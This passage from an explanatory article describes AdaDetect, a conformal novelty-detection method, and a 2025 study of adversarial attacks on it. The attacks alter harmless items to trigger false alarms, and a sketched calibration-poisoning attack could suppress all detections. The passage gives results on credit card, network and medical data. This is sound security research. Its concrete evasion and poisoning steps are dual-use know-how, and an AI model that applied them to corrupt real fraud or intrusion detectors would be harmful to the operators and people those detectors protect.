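The owner could draw a new threshold once a day instead of at every attempt. Repeating a detected attack on the same day would then be useless, but the attacker could use that day's attempts to search for the threshold, just as spammers can find a filter's boundary with a few test messages. Redrawing more often makes the search harder but gives the attacker more independent chances to get through. Blocking an attacker after one flagged attempt limits both the search and the repeated chances, unless the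 attacker can easily get new accounts or addresses.

### A threshold computed from the batch

A threshold can also move because the detector recomputes it from the inputs it is judging. AdaDetect, a method from 2024, does this for novelty detection. The detector has a sample of typical items and has to find the unusual ones in a new batch, such as fraudulent card payments among ordinary ones. AdaDetect limits the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of flagged items that are harmless:

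FDR = E[ V / max(R, 1) ],

where V is the number of harmless items flagged and R is the total number flagged. The FDR can be much higher than the false positive rate. If a system flags 10 of 900 harmless items and 90 novel ones, its false positive rate is 1.1%, but 10% of the flags are false.

Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection*, describe the method in four steps:

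1. Keep some of the typical items for calibration. Train a classifier to distinguish the rest from a mixture of the calibration items and the new batch.
2. Score every calibration item and every item in the batch, with higher scores for items that look more novel.
3. Give each item in the batch a p-value, equal to 1 plus the number of calibration items that score higher, divided by 1 plus the total number of calibration items.
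4. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For a batch of N items and a target FDR of α, find the largest i for which at least i items have p-values no higher than αi/N, and flag those items.

The training in step 1 treats calibration items and batch items alike, so a harmless item's score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. Its p-value is therefore evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the FDR guarantee depends on this.

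With 1,000 calibration items, a batch of 1,000 and a target of 10%, the cut-off for the p-value is 0.01 if AdaDetect flags 100 items. An item is then flagged if at most nine calibration items score higher. If AdaDetect flags 300 items, the cut-off is 0.03 and the limit rises to 29, so having more flagged items in a batch makes it easier to flag others. An item with a p-value of 0.008 is flagged in a batch with 100 flags, but would pass if attackers hid half of the others and the cut-off fell to 0.005. An attacker who learned the cut-off for one batch would not know it for the next, and altering some items can change both the classifier and the cut-off.

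AdaDetect is still a standard baseline. In *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026), it keeps the FDR at its target but finds substantially fewer novel items than the paper's proposed method.

### Making harmless items look novel

Zhang and colleagues study an attacker who tries to cause false alarms by altering m harmless items in the batch to raise their scores. The attacker does not alter the typical items used for training and calibration.

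In the full-information attack, the attacker has all the data, knows which items in the batch are harmless, and knows every setting of AdaDetect. The attacker trains a separate classifier on the correctly labelled data, then alters each chosen item with a label-only attack, such as HopSkipJump or the Boundary Attack, until this classifier classifies it as novel. AdaDetect then runs on the altered batch.

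The label-query attack requires only the batch and a single query asking AdaDetect which items it would flag. The attacker uses the answers as labels to train a substitute classifier, then alters items that AdaDetect did not flag until the substitute classifies them as novel. HopSkipJump's many queries all go to the substitute. Zhang and colleagues expect that attacking AdaDetect's output directly could take too many queries to be practical, because the attacker has to alter many items to change the FDR and each alteration takes several queries.

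Both attacks stop when the attacker's classifier gives an item a score of 0.5. They don't use AdaDetect's cut-off, which may be different. The batch may help the attacker somewhat, since each altered item that AdaDetect flags makes the cut-off more lenient for the rest.

### A bound on the false discovery rate

Zhang and colleagues prove that after the full-information attack,

FDR ≤ α + m · E[ 1/max(R, 1) ],

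where R is the number of items flagged after the attack. The proof counts false alarms on altered and unaltered items separately. The altered items can change the classifier and the cut-off, but calibration items and unaltered harmless items remain interchangeable, so the unaltered items still contribute at most α. At most m of the R flags can fall on altered items, which gives the second term.

With α = 0.1, m = 20 alterations and R = 100 flagged items, the bound is 0.1 + 20/100 = 0.3. If AdaDetect flags only 25 items, the same 20 alterations raise the bound to 0.9, so batches with few flags are the easiest to corrupt. Once m reaches 90% of R, the bound is 1 and gives the operator no information.

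Each experiment used 4,000 typical items for training, 1,000 for calibration and a batch of 1,000, of which 900 were harmless. The target FDR was 10%. These are the average FDRs over 20 runs, with random forests for both AdaDetect and the attacker, and HopSkipJump as the method of alteration:

| Data | Items altered | No attack | Full information | Labels only | Estimated bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
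| Synthetic, independent Gaussian | 50 | 8% | 36% | 34% | 43% |
| Synthetic, independent Gaussian | 200 | 8% | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Synthetic, non-Gaussian | 50 | 8% | 40% | 20% | 42% |
| Synthetic, non-Gaussian | 200 | 8% | 71% | 64% | 78% |
| Credit card payments | 200 | 8% | 60% | 56% | 85% |
| Space shuttle sensors | 200 | 1% | 65% | 66% | 73% |
| Network connections | 200 | 4% | 48% | 45% | 69% |
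| Mammograms | 200 | 4% | 51% | 45% | 88% |

If AdaDetect flagged all 200 altered items, all 100 novel ones and nothing else, the FDR would be 200/300, or 67%. The attacks on the Gaussian data reach this figure, so nearly every alteration must have worked.

The label-query attack is usually almost as effective as the full-information attack. It is much less effective on the non-Gaussian data with 50 alterations, where AdaDetect had found only 55% of the novel items before the attack and so gave the attacker poor labels. The attacker doesn't need to know what kind of model AdaDetect uses. When AdaDetect used a random forest and the attacker trained a neural network as the substitute and altered items with the Boundary Attack, the label-query attack still raised the FDR to between 50% and 67% on the four real datasets.

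"Worst case", Zhang and colleagues' term for the full-information attack, describes the bound better than the attack. When the attacker and the detector both used random forests, the label-query version of the Boundary Attack produced a higher FDR than the full-information version on three of the four real datasets. Both versions attack a stand-in for AdaDetect, and more accurate labels don't guarantee a better stand-in.

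The attacks also made AdaDetect find more of the truly novel items. On the mammograms, the share it found rose from 48% to 67% in the full-information attack with HopSkipJump. A likely reason is that the extra flags loosened the cut-off, so AdaDetect also flagged novel items that had narrowly missed it. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that some of the altered items near the boundary were novel to begin with, but this can't explain the full-information result, because that attacker alters only harmless items. An operator who saw more genuine discoveries might not suspect an attack.

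The experiments don't limit how far the attacker may change an item, and Zhang and colleagues don't report the size of the changes. A card payment altered enough to look like fraud may no longer count as ordinary, so it is hard to say how many of these false alarms were errors. The attacker also has to control 200 of the 900 harmless items, and the label-query version works only if the operator reveals its flags and then accepts an altered version of the same batch.

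Zhang and colleagues leave attacks on the calibration data to future work, and these could require far fewer items. Suppose an attacker plants 10 items among the 1,000 used for calibration that all score higher than anything in the batch. Every p-value is then at least 11/1,001, or about 0.011. With 100 novel items in the batch, the cut-off for 100 flags is 0.01, so AdaDetect would probably flag nothing.
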